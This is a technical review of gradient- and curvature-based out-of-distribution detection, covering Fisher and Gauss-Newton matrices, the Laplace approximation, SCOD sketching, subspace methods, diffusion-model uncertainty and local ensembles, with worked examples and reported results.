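# Detecting novel inputs from gradient subspaces and Fisher information

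## What a network's gradients record about its training data

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing when an input is unlike those a machine-learning model was trained on. A neural network computes an output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training sets the weights so that the outputs match known answers on a collection of examples, but it doesn't teach the network to decline to answer. Miani (2026) points out in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* that a network trained to sort pictures into cats and dogs will return some answer even for a picture of a pizza. One family of detectors uses the network's gradients, which describe how its output would change if its weights changed slightly. These detectors compare the gradient at a new input with the gradients at the training inputs and treat a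 poor match as a sign that the input is novel.

### The task and its yardsticks

*Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) states the task in a form that fits most of these methods. Given a trained network and its training data, the task is to build a function that assigns a single number to any new input. The number should be low for inputs from the training distribution and high for novel inputs, meaning those unlike inputs from that distribution. The new input has no label, and the network's weights don't change.

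Researchers test a novelty score on held-out examples from the training distribution and on examples from other distributions. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector scores a random novel input above a random familiar one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) is the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better.

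Two detectors can have the same AUROC but very different FPR95s. If nine in ten novel inputs score above every familiar input and the rest score below them all, the AUROC is 0.90 and the FPR95 is 10%. If every novel input instead scores at the 90th percentile of the familiar ones, the AUROC is still 0.90, but the FPR95 is 100%, because the threshold is at the 95th percentile. Both figures also depend on which novel inputs the experimenter chose, so a good result on one set is weak evidence of a good result on another.

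### Two gradients, one of which needs a label

A network with p weights θ maps an input x to t outputs f(x, θ). In a classifier, the outputs are usually logits, raw scores that softmax turns into class probabilities. The prediction gradient is the derivative of the output with respect to the weights. With several outputs, it is a t × p matrix called the Jacobian, J(x). It depends only on the input and the weights, so computing it requires no label.

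The loss gradient is the derivative, with respect to the parameters θ, of the loss on an example (x, y), where the loss ℓ measures how badly the output misses the label y. By the chain rule it equals J(x)ᵀg, where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. For squared error, g is f(x, θ) − y. For cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, g is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a one at the correct class. Both depend on y, so a method that computes a loss gradient at an unlabelled input must assume a label, such as the class the network predicts. The loss gradient also shrinks towards zero as the network fits an example better, but the prediction gradient at the same input need not shrink.

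Prediction gradients matter for novelty because they determine how learning spreads from one input to another. For a small change Δ in the weights, a first-order expansion gives

f(x′, θ + Δ) ≈ f(x′, θ) + J(x′)Δ.

Let Δ be one step of gradient descent, with step size η, on a training example (x, y). Then Δ = −ηJ(x)ᵀg, and the output at x′ moves by

−η J(x′)J(x)ᵀ g.

For a network with a single output, J(x′)J(x)ᵀ is the inner product of the prediction gradients at x′ and x. When it is large, a weight update on x also changes the output at x′ substantially, and when it is zero, the update leaves that output unchanged to first order. The matrix of these products for all pairs of inputs in a dataset is the neural tangent kernel.

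One model in Miani's thesis is a straight line, f(x) = θ₁x + θ₂, with a single training example whose input is 1/3 and label is 1. The prediction gradient at x is (x, 1), so its inner product with the gradient at the training input is x/3 + 1. An update on the training example moves the output at x = 3 by 1.8 times as much as the output at the training input. At x = −3 the inner product is zero, so the output does not move.

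The plain inner product treats all directions in weight space alike, so many detectors reweight it by how tightly the training data constrain each direction. For example, *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues, 2021) measures the similarity of two labelled examples by the inner product of their loss gradients, weighted by an inverse curvature matrix. Several such matrices exist, and researchers use their names loosely.

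### Four matrices for curvature

Curvature here means how fast the training loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. Its most direct measure is the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, writes it as two terms:

H = (1/n) Σᵢ J(xᵢ)ᵀ Lᵢ J(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢⱼ ∇²fⱼ(xᵢ).

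The sums run over the n training examples and the t outputs. Lᵢ is the t-by-t matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, gᵢⱼ is the j-th entry of g for example i, and ∇²fⱼ holds the second derivatives of the network itself. The first term is the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which approximates the Hessian well when the network fits its training data, because the entries gᵢⱼ are then close to zero.

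G also has no negative eigenvalues as long as the loss is convex in the outputs, as the usual losses are. The Hessian can have them, and Dawid and colleagues note that some small ones remain even after training. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model on a standard text corpus and found extremely large negative eigenvalues. That model's training data are not public, so its weights may not be near a minimum of the loss on that text. But a method that inverts the matrix to obtain a variance cannot use negative eigenvalues of any size, which is one reason to prefer G.

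The Fisher information matrix F starts from the predictions instead of the loss. A network with the usual outputs defines a probability distribution p(y | x, θ) over outcomes, and

F = (1/n) Σᵢ E[s sᵀ], with s = ∇ log p(y | xᵢ, θ),

where the expectation E runs over outcomes y drawn from the model's own distribution at xᵢ. No observed label enters. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, show what the matrix measures: after a small weight change Δ, the model's predictions differ from the old ones by about ½ΔᵀFΔ. The unit here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

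For squared error and for softmax cross-entropy, F and G are the same matrix. Martens's general condition is that the loss is the negative log-likelihood of an exponential-family distribution and the network's outputs are that distribution's natural parameters. Lᵢ then does not depend on the label, so it makes no difference whether the label comes from the data or from the model. The condition can fail in ordinary practice, for example when a network outputs both a mean and a log-variance. The loss is then no longer convex in the outputs and the Gauss-Newton matrix is not well defined, though the Fisher matrix still is.

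The fourth matrix, the "empirical Fisher", uses the formula for F but replaces labels drawn from the model with the observed label yᵢ. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows why this change matters, using squared error and one output. In that case, F is the average of J(xᵢ)ᵀJ(xᵢ), while the empirical Fisher multiplies each term by the squared error on that example. As the fit improves, the empirical Fisher goes to zero and F approaches the Hessian. The two matrices agree at the minimum only if the model can represent the true distribution and has seen enough data for its size, and large networks rarely meet the second condition. Saving computation is not much of a reason to use the empirical Fisher, since a single label sampled from the model gives an unbiased estimate of F with the same amount of computation.

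| Matrix | What stands between J(xᵢ)ᵀ and J(xᵢ) | Uses observed labels | Can have negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian | Lᵢ, plus a separate term in the network's second derivatives | Yes | Yes |
| Gauss-Newton | Lᵢ | Not for squared error or softmax cross-entropy | No, if the loss is convex in the outputs |
| Fisher | Average of g gᵀ over outcomes from the model | No | No |
| Empirical Fisher | g gᵀ at the observed label | Yes | No |

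Readers of the primary papers need this table because the papers use the names inconsistently. Statisticians often call the matrix F above the "empirical Fisher", since its inputs are a sample. *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) uses the phrase for the Gauss-Newton matrix. Sharma and colleagues incorrectly replace the Gauss-Newton matrix with the empirical Fisher in the formula for the Hessian. They add that the remaining term vanishes for networks with ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. Martens makes the same claim, but it is wrong for any network with more than one layer of weights, because the output contains products of weights from different layers, and a product has a nonzero mixed second derivative. More recent work tends to state which matrix it means. *Under the Influence* (2026), a comparison of methods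 for tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples, calls the version with labels drawn from the model the "true" Fisher and distinguishes it from the empirical one.

### Few steep directions, many flat ones

The Gauss-Newton matrix has p rows and p columns, so it is far too big to store when p is in the millions, but its structure helps. Stacking the Jacobians of all n training examples gives a matrix with nt rows. The Gauss-Newton matrix is a product with this stack on both sides, so its rank, the number of independent directions in which it is not zero, is at most nt. For a classifier with 25 million weights trained on 50,000 images in ten classes, the bound is 500,000, so at least 24.5 million independent directions have no Gauss-Newton curvature.

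The bound is not useful when data are plentiful. For a large language model, every predicted token counts as an example and there are tens of thousands of outputs, so nt can far exceed p. But experiments show that the eigenvalues fall off fast. Miani computed the leading Gauss-Newton eigenvalues of trained networks with 15,000, 40,000 and 300,000 weights and found exponential decay in each. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports that the Hessian of a ten-class classifier had eight eigenvalues well above the rest, ranging from 20.5 to 828.6. The largest was about 62,000 times the median of the remaining eigenvalues, which was 0.0134.

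*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) describes a persistent pattern in which most eigenvalues lie near zero and a few are isolated outliers. It attributes this pattern to the network being slightly displaced from a nearby, highly symmetric configuration. The same mechanism produces similar structure in the Gauss-Newton matrix. A detector can therefore capture most of the curvature by keeping only the top k eigenvectors, which requires storing k times p numbers. It is less clear that these eigenvectors capture most of what matters for detecting novelty, because a novel input's gradient may lie along the discarded directions.

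Flat directions are weight changes that leave the training loss almost unchanged. In the straight-line example, raising θ₁ by 3 and lowering θ₂ by 1 pivots the line about the training point at x = 1/3. The prediction there stays at 1, while the prediction at any other x changes by 3x − 1. The training data don't determine how far the line should pivot. The residual of the gradient (x, 1), after subtracting its projection onto the training gradient (1/3, 1), has a length of about 0.95 times the distance between x and 1/3, so this length can serve as a novelty score computed from gradients alone.

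In a deep network, however, flat directions are flat only for small steps, because the argument rests on a first-order expansion. Few eigenvalues are exactly zero, so the user of the method has to decide which ones to count as zero. Some flat directions also have nothing to do with missing data. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the output for any input. Such a direction doesn't affect a gradient-based score, because the prediction gradient at every input is orthogonal to it. A flat direction adds to the score only if moving along it changes the output at the test input.

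### Uncertainty that more data could remove

The freedom to move along flat directions is a form of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more training data could remove. Another kind of uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself. A fair coin stays unpredictable after a million recorded tosses, and more tosses would not improve the predictions of a network that already gives heads a probability of one half.

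A network can learn how random outcomes are from its training examples, because similar inputs with different labels show how much the outcomes scatter. The labels don't show where data is lacking. Miani demonstrates this with a network that maps points in a plane to images of handwritten digits. One version also output a variance for each image. Near the training data, these variances were sensible, with high values along the edges of the strokes. But the network was most confident at a point far from all the data, where it had to extrapolate the variance like any other output. Miani then trained a probability distribution over the weights instead and measured how much the images varied between draws of the weights. This variance was sensible both near the data and far from it. The evidence is a single figure from a two-dimensional example, but the need to extrapolate a learned variance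 is not specific to that example.

The simplest way to get variation across weights is to train many networks and see where they differ. Miani trains 100 small networks on the same four points, each with 1,741 weights and its own random start. The compute required grows with the number of networks, which rules out the method for models with billions of weights. The Laplace approximation needs only one trained network and the curvature of its loss. It is a Gaussian over the weights, centred on their trained values and widest along the directions where the loss is flattest.

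## The Bayesian view: novelty as variance under the weight posterior

Training produces one set of weights, but many other sets would fit the same data about as well. All of these networks make nearly the same prediction on some inputs, so it hardly matters which one training found. When their predictions differ widely, the trained network's prediction depends more on its random starting weights than on the data. In the Bayesian view, an input is novel if plausible networks make widely different predictions on it.

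This view is attractive mainly because it doesn't require a theory of which differences between inputs matter. Two photographs can differ in thousands of ways that have nothing to do with the task, and a detector that models the photographs would have to learn to ignore those differences. If we measure novelty by how much predictions vary across plausible weights, a difference counts only if it makes the prediction less certain. The approach also needs no examples of novel inputs. A researcher chooses a prior, which describes how plausible each set of weights is before any data arrive, and Bayes' rule then determines how plausible each set is afterwards.

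The prior is also the weak point of the Bayesian view, because it alone determines how far the weights can vary where the training data don't constrain them, and nobody has well-founded beliefs about the individual weights of a network. The view also implies that an input is familiar whenever all plausible networks agree on it, however strange the input looks.

### The Laplace approximation and its variance

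The posterior, the distribution over weights given the data, is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of the training labels. The usual prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, with the same precision a (the inverse of the variance) for every weight. If the loss ℓ is a negative log-likelihood, the negative logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

E(θ) = Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ) + (a/2)‖θ‖².

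This is the summed training loss plus a weight-decay penalty, so training with weight decay already searches for the peak of the posterior. Computing the whole posterior would require an integral over all p weights, which is infeasible for a large network. In 1992 David MacKay applied the Laplace approximation to neural networks. This much older method approximates the posterior with a Gaussian fitted at its peak.

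The derivation is short, and Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, set it out for a software library. Expand E to second order around the trained weights θ*. The first-order term is zero at a minimum, which leaves

E(θ) ≈ E(θ*) + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀ(nH + aI)(θ − θ*).

The posterior is proportional to e^(−E), so it becomes a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance (nH + aI)⁻¹. The factor n appears because H is the curvature of the average loss, while the posterior depends on the sum. Replacing H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G removes the negative eigenvalues. The prior precision a then also acts as damping, since any positive value makes nG + aI invertible.

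The next step carries the uncertainty from the weights to the output. To first order, f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ*) + J(x)(θ − θ*), and a linear function of a Gaussian variable is itself Gaussian. The covariance of the output is

V(x) = J(x)(nG + aI)⁻¹J(x)ᵀ.

For a network with one output, V(x) is a single number, the variance of the prediction across plausible weights. It contains only epistemic uncertainty; in regression, label noise is a separate term.

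Drawing weights from the Gaussian and running the original network with each draw usually works worse than using this linear formula. G is the exact curvature of the linearised model's loss, so the Gaussian describes that model. Along flat directions, a draw can land far from θ*, where the original network no longer fits its training data. Weber and colleagues compared the two procedures on a small network fitted to a noisy sine wave, using the full curvature matrix and four ways of tuning the damping and noise. The negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, ranged from 0.51 to 1.44 with the linear formula and from 2.12 to 4.36 with the original network. The gap shrank to about 0.3 or less when only the last layer's weights varied, where one would expect the procedures to nearly agree because the output is already linear in those weights.

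The eigenvectors uⱼ of G, with eigenvalues λⱼ, show what the variance measures. For one output,

V(x) = Σⱼ (J(x)uⱼ)² / (nλⱼ + a).

Each term is the squared component of the prediction gradient along one direction, divided by the precision that the data and the prior together give the weights in that direction. Directions of high curvature add little to the variance. A flat direction adds its squared component divided by the damping a, so its contribution is large if a is small. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that if the gradient is orthogonal to every training gradient, only the prior's variance ‖J(x)‖²/a is left.

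Suppose the model is the straight line θ₁x + θ₂, with one training point at x = 1/3, label noise of variance 1 and prior precision a = 0.01. The posterior variance of the output is 0.99 at the training point, about the same as the variance of the label noise. At x = 3 it is 643. At x = −3 it equals the prior variance, 10/0.01 = 1,000, because the gradient there is orthogonal to the training gradient.

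### SCOD, from expected divergence to a squared residual

Inverting nG + aI directly is infeasible for a network with millions of weights. Sharma and colleagues built a detector, SCOD (Sketching Curvature for Out-of-Distribution Detection), that avoids this inversion. They start by measuring disagreement as how far the predictions at x move on average, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, when weights are drawn from the Laplace posterior.

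For a small weight change Δ the divergence is about ½ΔᵀF(x)Δ. Here F(x) = J(x)ᵀΛ(x)J(x) is the Fisher matrix of the single input x, and Λ(x) is the t × t Fisher matrix of the output distribution with respect to the network's outputs. Let Σ = (nF + aI)⁻¹ be the posterior covariance, with the Fisher matrix F of the training set standing in for the Hessian. Since the average of ΔΔᵀ is Σ, the average of ΔᵀF(x)Δ is the trace

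S(x) = Tr(F(x)Σ).

SCOD's score omits the factor ½, which doesn't change how it ranks inputs. The trace form lets the detector compute the score without sampling weights.

This score is closely related to the linearised variance, because Tr(F(x)Σ) equals Tr(Λ(x)V(x)). In regression with unit noise, Λ(x) is the identity and the score is the total variance of the outputs. In a two-class classifier that gives one class the probability q, the score is q(1 − q)V(x). The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and about 0.001 when q is 0.999. A novel input that the network classifies very confidently can therefore get a low score even if its logit is highly uncertain. Sharma and colleagues stress that SCOD doesn't use the output's uncertainty directly, but that uncertainty still affects the score through q(1 − q).

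The next step is to avoid the large inverse. Write F(x) = L(x)L(x)ᵀ, where L(x) has p rows and only t columns, and let λⱼ and uⱼ now be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of F. The Woodbury identity, a formula for inverting a simple matrix plus a low-rank one, turns the trace into

S(x) = (1/a) [ ‖L(x)‖² − Σⱼ wⱼ‖uⱼᵀL(x)‖² ], with wⱼ = λⱼ / (λⱼ + a/n).

The first term is the uncertainty under the prior alone, and the sum is how much of it the training data remove. The weight wⱼ is close to one in directions that the data constrain strongly and close to zero in directions where the loss is flat.

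SCOD keeps only the k largest eigenvalues. Every term in the subtracted sum is positive or zero, so dropping terms can only raise the score. Truncation is equivalent to assuming that the training data contained no information about the discarded directions. The excess is at most the largest discarded weight, wₖ₊₁, times the first term, ‖L(x)‖²/a, because the squared projections add up to at most ‖L(x)‖². This bound is tighter than the one in the paper, which adds up the discarded weights. Either bound is useful only if the discarded eigenvalues are well below a/n.

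Sharma and colleagues argue that overestimating uncertainty is safer than underestimating it. That is reasonable for a single estimate, but a detector depends on how inputs' scores compare. Truncation also raises the scores of familiar inputs whose gradients lie partly in discarded directions, which can cause false alarms.

The weights wⱼ also matter less than one might expect from the formula. In one experiment n was 5,000 and a was 1, so a/n was 0.0002, and Sharma and colleagues note that the leading eigenvalues are rarely that small. The retained weights were therefore close to one. This made the score nearly equal to the squared length of the part of the gradient outside the span of the top eigenvectors, and changing the damping made little difference over a wide range.

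### A one-pass sketch of the Fisher matrix

Finding the top eigenvectors is the remaining difficulty, because even the stack of training gradients is too large to store. SCOD uses a sketch, a randomly compressed copy of the matrix. It starts with two random matrices, Ω and Ψ, which have p columns each and T rows between them. For each training input, the algorithm

1. computes L(xᵢ) with t backward passes through the network;
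2. multiplies it by Ω and Ψ, which gives two small matrices;
3. multiplies these by L(xᵢ)ᵀ and adds the results to two running averages.

Multiplying in this order never produces a p × p matrix. Since every step is linear in the Fisher matrix, the averages after one pass over the data are exactly ΩF and ΨF. Their rows are random linear combinations of the rows of F, and because F has few large eigenvalues, they lie mostly in the span of its top eigenvectors. A standard algorithm then recovers approximate eigenvectors from the two averages. For k eigenvectors, the recommended value from the algorithm's theory is T = 6k + 4.

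For a network with 11.2 million weights, Sharma and colleagues used T = 46 and k = 7. The sketch holds about 514 million numbers, compared with 125 trillion for the full Fisher matrix. Processing 30,000 images took less than half an hour on a consumer graphics card. Memory use still grows in proportion to both p and T, though the later Sketched Lanczos method reduces it. The sketch also weakens the guarantee about truncation, because that guarantee assumes exact eigenvectors, and an approximate eigenvector can remove uncertainty that remains after seeing the data.

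### SCOD's results in 2021

Sharma and colleagues tested SCOD on six tasks, with networks of about 11,000 to 11 million weights. Three were regression tasks. The first was predicting the quality of wines, with red wines as familiar inputs and white wines as novel ones. The second was estimating the angle of a rotated handwritten 2. The third, TaxiNet, was estimating an aircraft's position on a runway from a wing-mounted camera. The TaxiNet network was trained on flight simulator images of clear mornings, and the novel images had clouds or came from later in the day. The other three were classification tasks. Two used handwritten digits, with other digits and pictures of clothing as novel inputs, and the third used small photographs from CIFAR-10, with images from TinyImageNet as novel inputs.

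The baselines included an ensemble of five networks trained from different starting points and a Laplace approximation with Kronecker-factored curvature, which ignores interactions between layers. Another was local ensembles, which score an input by the part of its gradient outside the leading Hessian directions. The simplest was the entropy of the network's class probabilities. It gave every input the same score on regression tasks, because a regression network doesn't output class probabilities.

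| Task | SCOD, all layers | SCOD, last layers | Five networks | Local ensembles | Kronecker Laplace | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.966 | 0.963 | 0.870 | 0.933 | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Rotated digit | 0.909 | 0.952 | 0.788 | 0.677 | 0.779 | 0.500 |
| TaxiNet | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.842 | 0.994 | 0.500 |
| Digits 0 and 1 | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.982 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.972 |
| Five digits | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.965 | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
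| CIFAR-10 | 0.908 | 0.932 | not run | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.922 |

These AUROC figures support the method mainly for regression, where the network's output contains no competing signal. SCOD beat the ensemble by wide margins on wine and rotated digits without training additional networks. On TaxiNet, Sharma and colleagues also tried to separate inputs with large prediction errors from those with small ones, and SCOD again did about as well as the ensemble. In classification, output entropy takes almost no extra computation and came within 0.013 AUROC of the better SCOD variant on every task.

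The comparison with the Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation is less informative than it looks. Sharma and colleagues found that the approximation needed strong regularization on the three classification tasks, which shrinks the posterior towards the single trained network. Its AUROC was then within 0.002 of output entropy's on all three tasks, so these results mostly show how a posterior with almost no width performs.

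Keeping more eigenvectors improved detection on the rotated digits, with diminishing returns. For a given k, a larger sketch made little difference as long as T was at least 6k + 4.

CIFAR-10 was the hardest case. SCOD scored 0.908 when applied to the whole network, below the 0.922 of output entropy. It reached 0.932 only when Sharma and colleagues restricted it to the last 15% of the layers. The restriction also freed memory, which they used to raise k from 12 to 30, so the two SCOD runs differ in both the layers covered and k. In a separate test, they fixed the sketch size and varied only the share of layers. An intermediate share worked best for TinyImageNet and photographs of house numbers, while the final linear layer alone worked best for CIFAR-10 classes they had left out of the sketch.

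The SCOD paper suggests that early layers compute generic features, which suit familiar and novel photographs equally well. It also suggests that a sketch of fixed size may approximate a larger matrix less accurately. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Scoring was also much slower than prediction, taking 57 milliseconds with the last layers and 141 with all of them, compared with 11 for a prediction.

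### More familiar data widen the gap

The variance formula predicts how these scores should change as the training set grows. Each new example adds a term to nG. In directions where the gradients of familiar examples keep having components, nλⱼ grows in proportion to n, so the variance falls as 1/n. In a direction orthogonal to all of their gradients, the variance stays at 1/a. In the straight-line example, repeating the single training point 100 times cuts the variance at x = 1/3 from 0.99 to 0.01, but the variance at x = −3 remains 1,000.

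Rosso and colleagues checked the first part of this prediction with a network small enough that they could compute the whole matrix. It had 50 hidden units and learned to separate two interlocking crescents of points, with training sets of 5 to 500 examples. The largest and the average eigenvalue of nG both grew linearly with n. The average variance on test points approached a 1/n decline for every prior precision they tried, from 0.001 to 1. But the test points came from the training distribution, so the experiment didn't test whether the variance of novel inputs stays high. In a real network, novel inputs usually share some directions with familiar ones, so their variance also falls as n grows.

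The decline is also harder to see in a classifier's probabilities than in its logits. Rosso and colleagues show that for two classes, the variance of the predicted probability q is about [q(1 − q)]² times the variance of the logit. As the network becomes confident, this factor approaches zero and hides any remaining uncertainty in the logit.

Rosso and colleagues ran two tests on language models and got different results. In the first, they trained a GPT-2 model on modular arithmetic and measured its uncertainty with dropout, which switches off random units, instead of the Laplace approximation. The uncertainty generally fell as the training set grew. In the second, they fine-tuned Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, by training only low-rank additions to its weight matrices, and applied the Laplace approximation to those additions. The uncertainty stayed flat however much fine-tuning data they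 used. They attribute this to the enormous amount of pre-training data. Another explanation, consistent with the formula, is that a is much larger than nλⱼ in most directions, so the prior dominates and more data hardly changes the variance. The score would then depend mostly on the length of the gradient and reflect little of the fine-tuning data.

### Choosing which weights may vary

SCOD lets all the weights vary and uses a small subspace only to record which directions the data constrain. Subspace Laplace methods instead let the weights vary only within a small subspace. They write θ = θ* + Pz, where P is a p × s matrix, and fit the Gaussian over the s entries of z.

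Faller and Martin (2025), in *Optimal Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, derived the best P for a given set of inputs X. Let J_X be the stack of their Jacobians and Ψ = (nG + aI)⁻¹ the full posterior covariance. The covariance of all the predictions together is then J_XΨJ_Xᵀ. The best approximation of rank s to such a matrix keeps its top s eigenvectors, U, and Faller and Martin prove that the choice

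P = ΨJ_XᵀU

reproduces exactly that approximation. In words, one finds the combinations of outputs that vary most under the posterior and then the weight changes responsible for that variation. These need not be the steepest directions of the loss, because the posterior varies least along those.

With this optimal choice, s could often be less than 1% of the number of weights. But finding it requires the inputs of interest, X, and the matrix Ψ, which is too large to compute. Faller and Martin's practical version replaces Ψ with a Kronecker-factored estimate and X with a sample of training inputs. On standard sets of handwritten digits and clothing images, ten dimensions brought the relative error of the predictive covariance below 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. Methods that pick individual weights missed nearly all of the covariance, with an error of about 1, until s was very large.

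Their test on corrupted digits matters more for detecting novelty. The optimal subspace still worked well across 15 kinds of corruption, but every practical version became less accurate, and all of them did badly on some kinds, such as fog and changes in brightness. A subspace chosen from training inputs can leave out directions that matter for a novel input. Faller and Martin prove that holding weights fixed can only lower the total variance, so their method errs by underestimating variance, whereas SCOD overestimates it. A detector built this way would tend to miss novel inputs, though their experiments measured only the accuracy of the covariance and did not test detection.

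Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, let the weights vary only along the steepest Gauss-Newton directions. They aimed for intervals that contain 90% of held-out measurements. The 1/n decline made this difficult, because the data fix the steepest directions so tightly that varying the weights along them hardly changes the predictions. On a one-dimensional regression problem, they needed 31 directions with 50 training points and 43 with 1,000.

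They fix this by using the average loss instead of the summed loss in the posterior, so that the variance no longer shrinks as n grows. Two directions were then enough. On a dataset of concrete strengths, with a network of about a million weights, three directions reached the target, while the standard posterior with 50 directions covered only about 60% of the measurements. The result was less encouraging for a model that generates molecules as strings of characters. With its trained weights, 8,692 of 10,000 strings were valid molecules. Under the averaged posterior, the number of valid strings fell to 6,863 with one direction and 4,435 with three, while the standard posterior left it almost unchanged.

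However, a posterior that gives good intervals on familiar data can still give a poor novelty score. If only the steepest directions are free, an input whose gradient is orthogonal to them has zero linearised variance, even though a detector should flag it. Averaging the loss doesn't solve this, because for a given prior and training set it gives the same variances, up to a constant factor, as the standard posterior with n times the damping.

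*Flow-Induced Diagonal Gaussian Processes*, by Lin, Patane and colleagues, describes a related method that avoids the problem by scoring the residual directly. Instead of fitting a Gaussian after training, they learn a distribution over a small set of variables that control a network's weights. Their novelty score multiplies each layer's features by the gradient of the loss under an assumed label and measures what remains after projection onto the learned subspace. They report an AUROC of 0.999 for a network trained on ImageNet, with house numbers and CIFAR-10 images as novel inputs. Their theorem guarantees perfect separation if the residual exceeds twice an approximation error. They acknowledge that they can't prove this condition holds without knowing the novel inputs, and support it with measured values of about 0.15 and 0.03.

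### Uncertainty in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image or a time series by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. Here we want to know whether a generated sample lies in a region where the model had little training data, since there is no new input to test. The spread of repeated samples doesn't measure this, because even a perfectly trained diffusion model produces varied samples.

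Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, isolate the part that comes from the weights. At step s, the model computes

xₛ₋₁ = cₛxₛ − bₛε(xₛ, s, θ) + fresh noise,

where ε is the network's estimate of the noise in xₛ, and cₛ and bₛ are fixed constants. Holding the random noise fixed, they apply the linearised Laplace variance to ε at every step and accumulate the result:

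Cₛ₋₁ = cₛ²Cₛ + bₛ²JₛΣJₛᵀ.

Jₛ is the Jacobian of ε at that step, Σ is the Laplace covariance of the weights, and C starts at zero. The trace of C after the last step is the sample's uncertainty score. The recursion is approximate because it ignores the correlation between earlier errors and the current one, which Gupta and colleagues found negligible in their checks. It also omits how ε changes when xₛ shifts.

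To make Σ manageable, their algorithm FLARE (Fisher-Laplace Randomized Estimator) picks a random subset of weights from all layers and holds the others fixed. To test it, they generated artificial time series, discarded the most uncertain ones, and trained a classifier to tell the rest from real data. If filtering removes the bad samples, the classifier's accuracy should fall towards chance. FLARE closed 93% of the gap to chance for sine waves and 74% for chirps, which are waves whose frequency changes over time. For damped sine waves, the paper's text gives 76% and its results table 85%. A version restricted to the last layer closed 47% of the gap for sine waves and 59% for chirps, but widened it by 19% for damped sine waves. BayesDiff, an earlier method that includes the sampling noise in its score, closed between 10% and 42% of the gap.

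The last layers were therefore a poor choice here, although they were the better choice for SCOD on CIFAR-10. The two studies differ in the type of network, the task and the approximation, so they don't support a general rule about which layers to use.

Gupta and colleagues also prove that FLARE's error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of sampled weights. To simplify the proof, they let the damping go to zero and replace the inverse of the curvature matrix with a pseudoinverse, which sets the variance along exactly flat directions to zero. With the true inverse, that variance would grow without limit as the damping goes to zero. The theorem therefore covers only the part of a gradient that lies in the span of the training gradients, but a novel sample's variance may come mostly from the part outside that span.

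## The underdetermination view: novelty as freedom the training data leave

The Laplace variance depends only on the prior in directions that the training data don't constrain. The underdetermination view is meant to avoid using a prior. On this view, a prediction is untrustworthy when many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well but give different predictions for the same input. *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) calls such a prediction underdetermined.

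The argument is that something other than the data, usually the random seed, must then have settled the prediction. With another seed the network might have given a different answer, and its user has no reason to prefer one run over the other. To measure this disagreement without training many networks, Madras and colleagues consider a "local ensemble", the set of networks that can be reached from one trained network by small weight changes that don't noticeably raise its training loss.

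Taken literally, the definition is too broad. A large network can usually fit its training data and also give almost any answer at one further input, so nearly every new prediction is underdetermined to some extent. A useful score has to measure how much the prediction varies, which requires deciding how far the weights may move in each direction. Madras and colleagues let them move equally far in every flat direction. This choice acts as a prior, and it depends on how the network is parameterized. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves every prediction unchanged but generally changes the score, because it doubles some entries of the gradient and halves others.

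### The local-ensemble score

Let the columns of U be the m eigenvectors of the Hessian whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, and suppose the loss is nearly flat in all the remaining directions. Multiplying a vector by Q = I − UUᵀ removes its components along the steep directions. To build the local ensemble, draw a random weight change δ with mean zero and covariance εI, and keep only the flat part, Δ = Qδ. Since Q is symmetric and QQ = Q, the covariance of Δ is εQ. For a network with one output, the prediction at x moves by J(x)Δ to first order, so its variance is

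ε J(x) Q J(x)ᵀ = ε ‖Q J(x)ᵀ‖².

The standard deviation is therefore √ε times the length of the residual, the part of the prediction gradient that lies outside the steep directions. Because ε is the same for every input, the residual's length ranks inputs in the same order as the standard deviation, so the detector doesn't need to sample weights. The perturbations don't have to be Gaussian. The trained weights must be at a minimum or a saddle point of the loss, because elsewhere a step can change the loss even in a direction without curvature.

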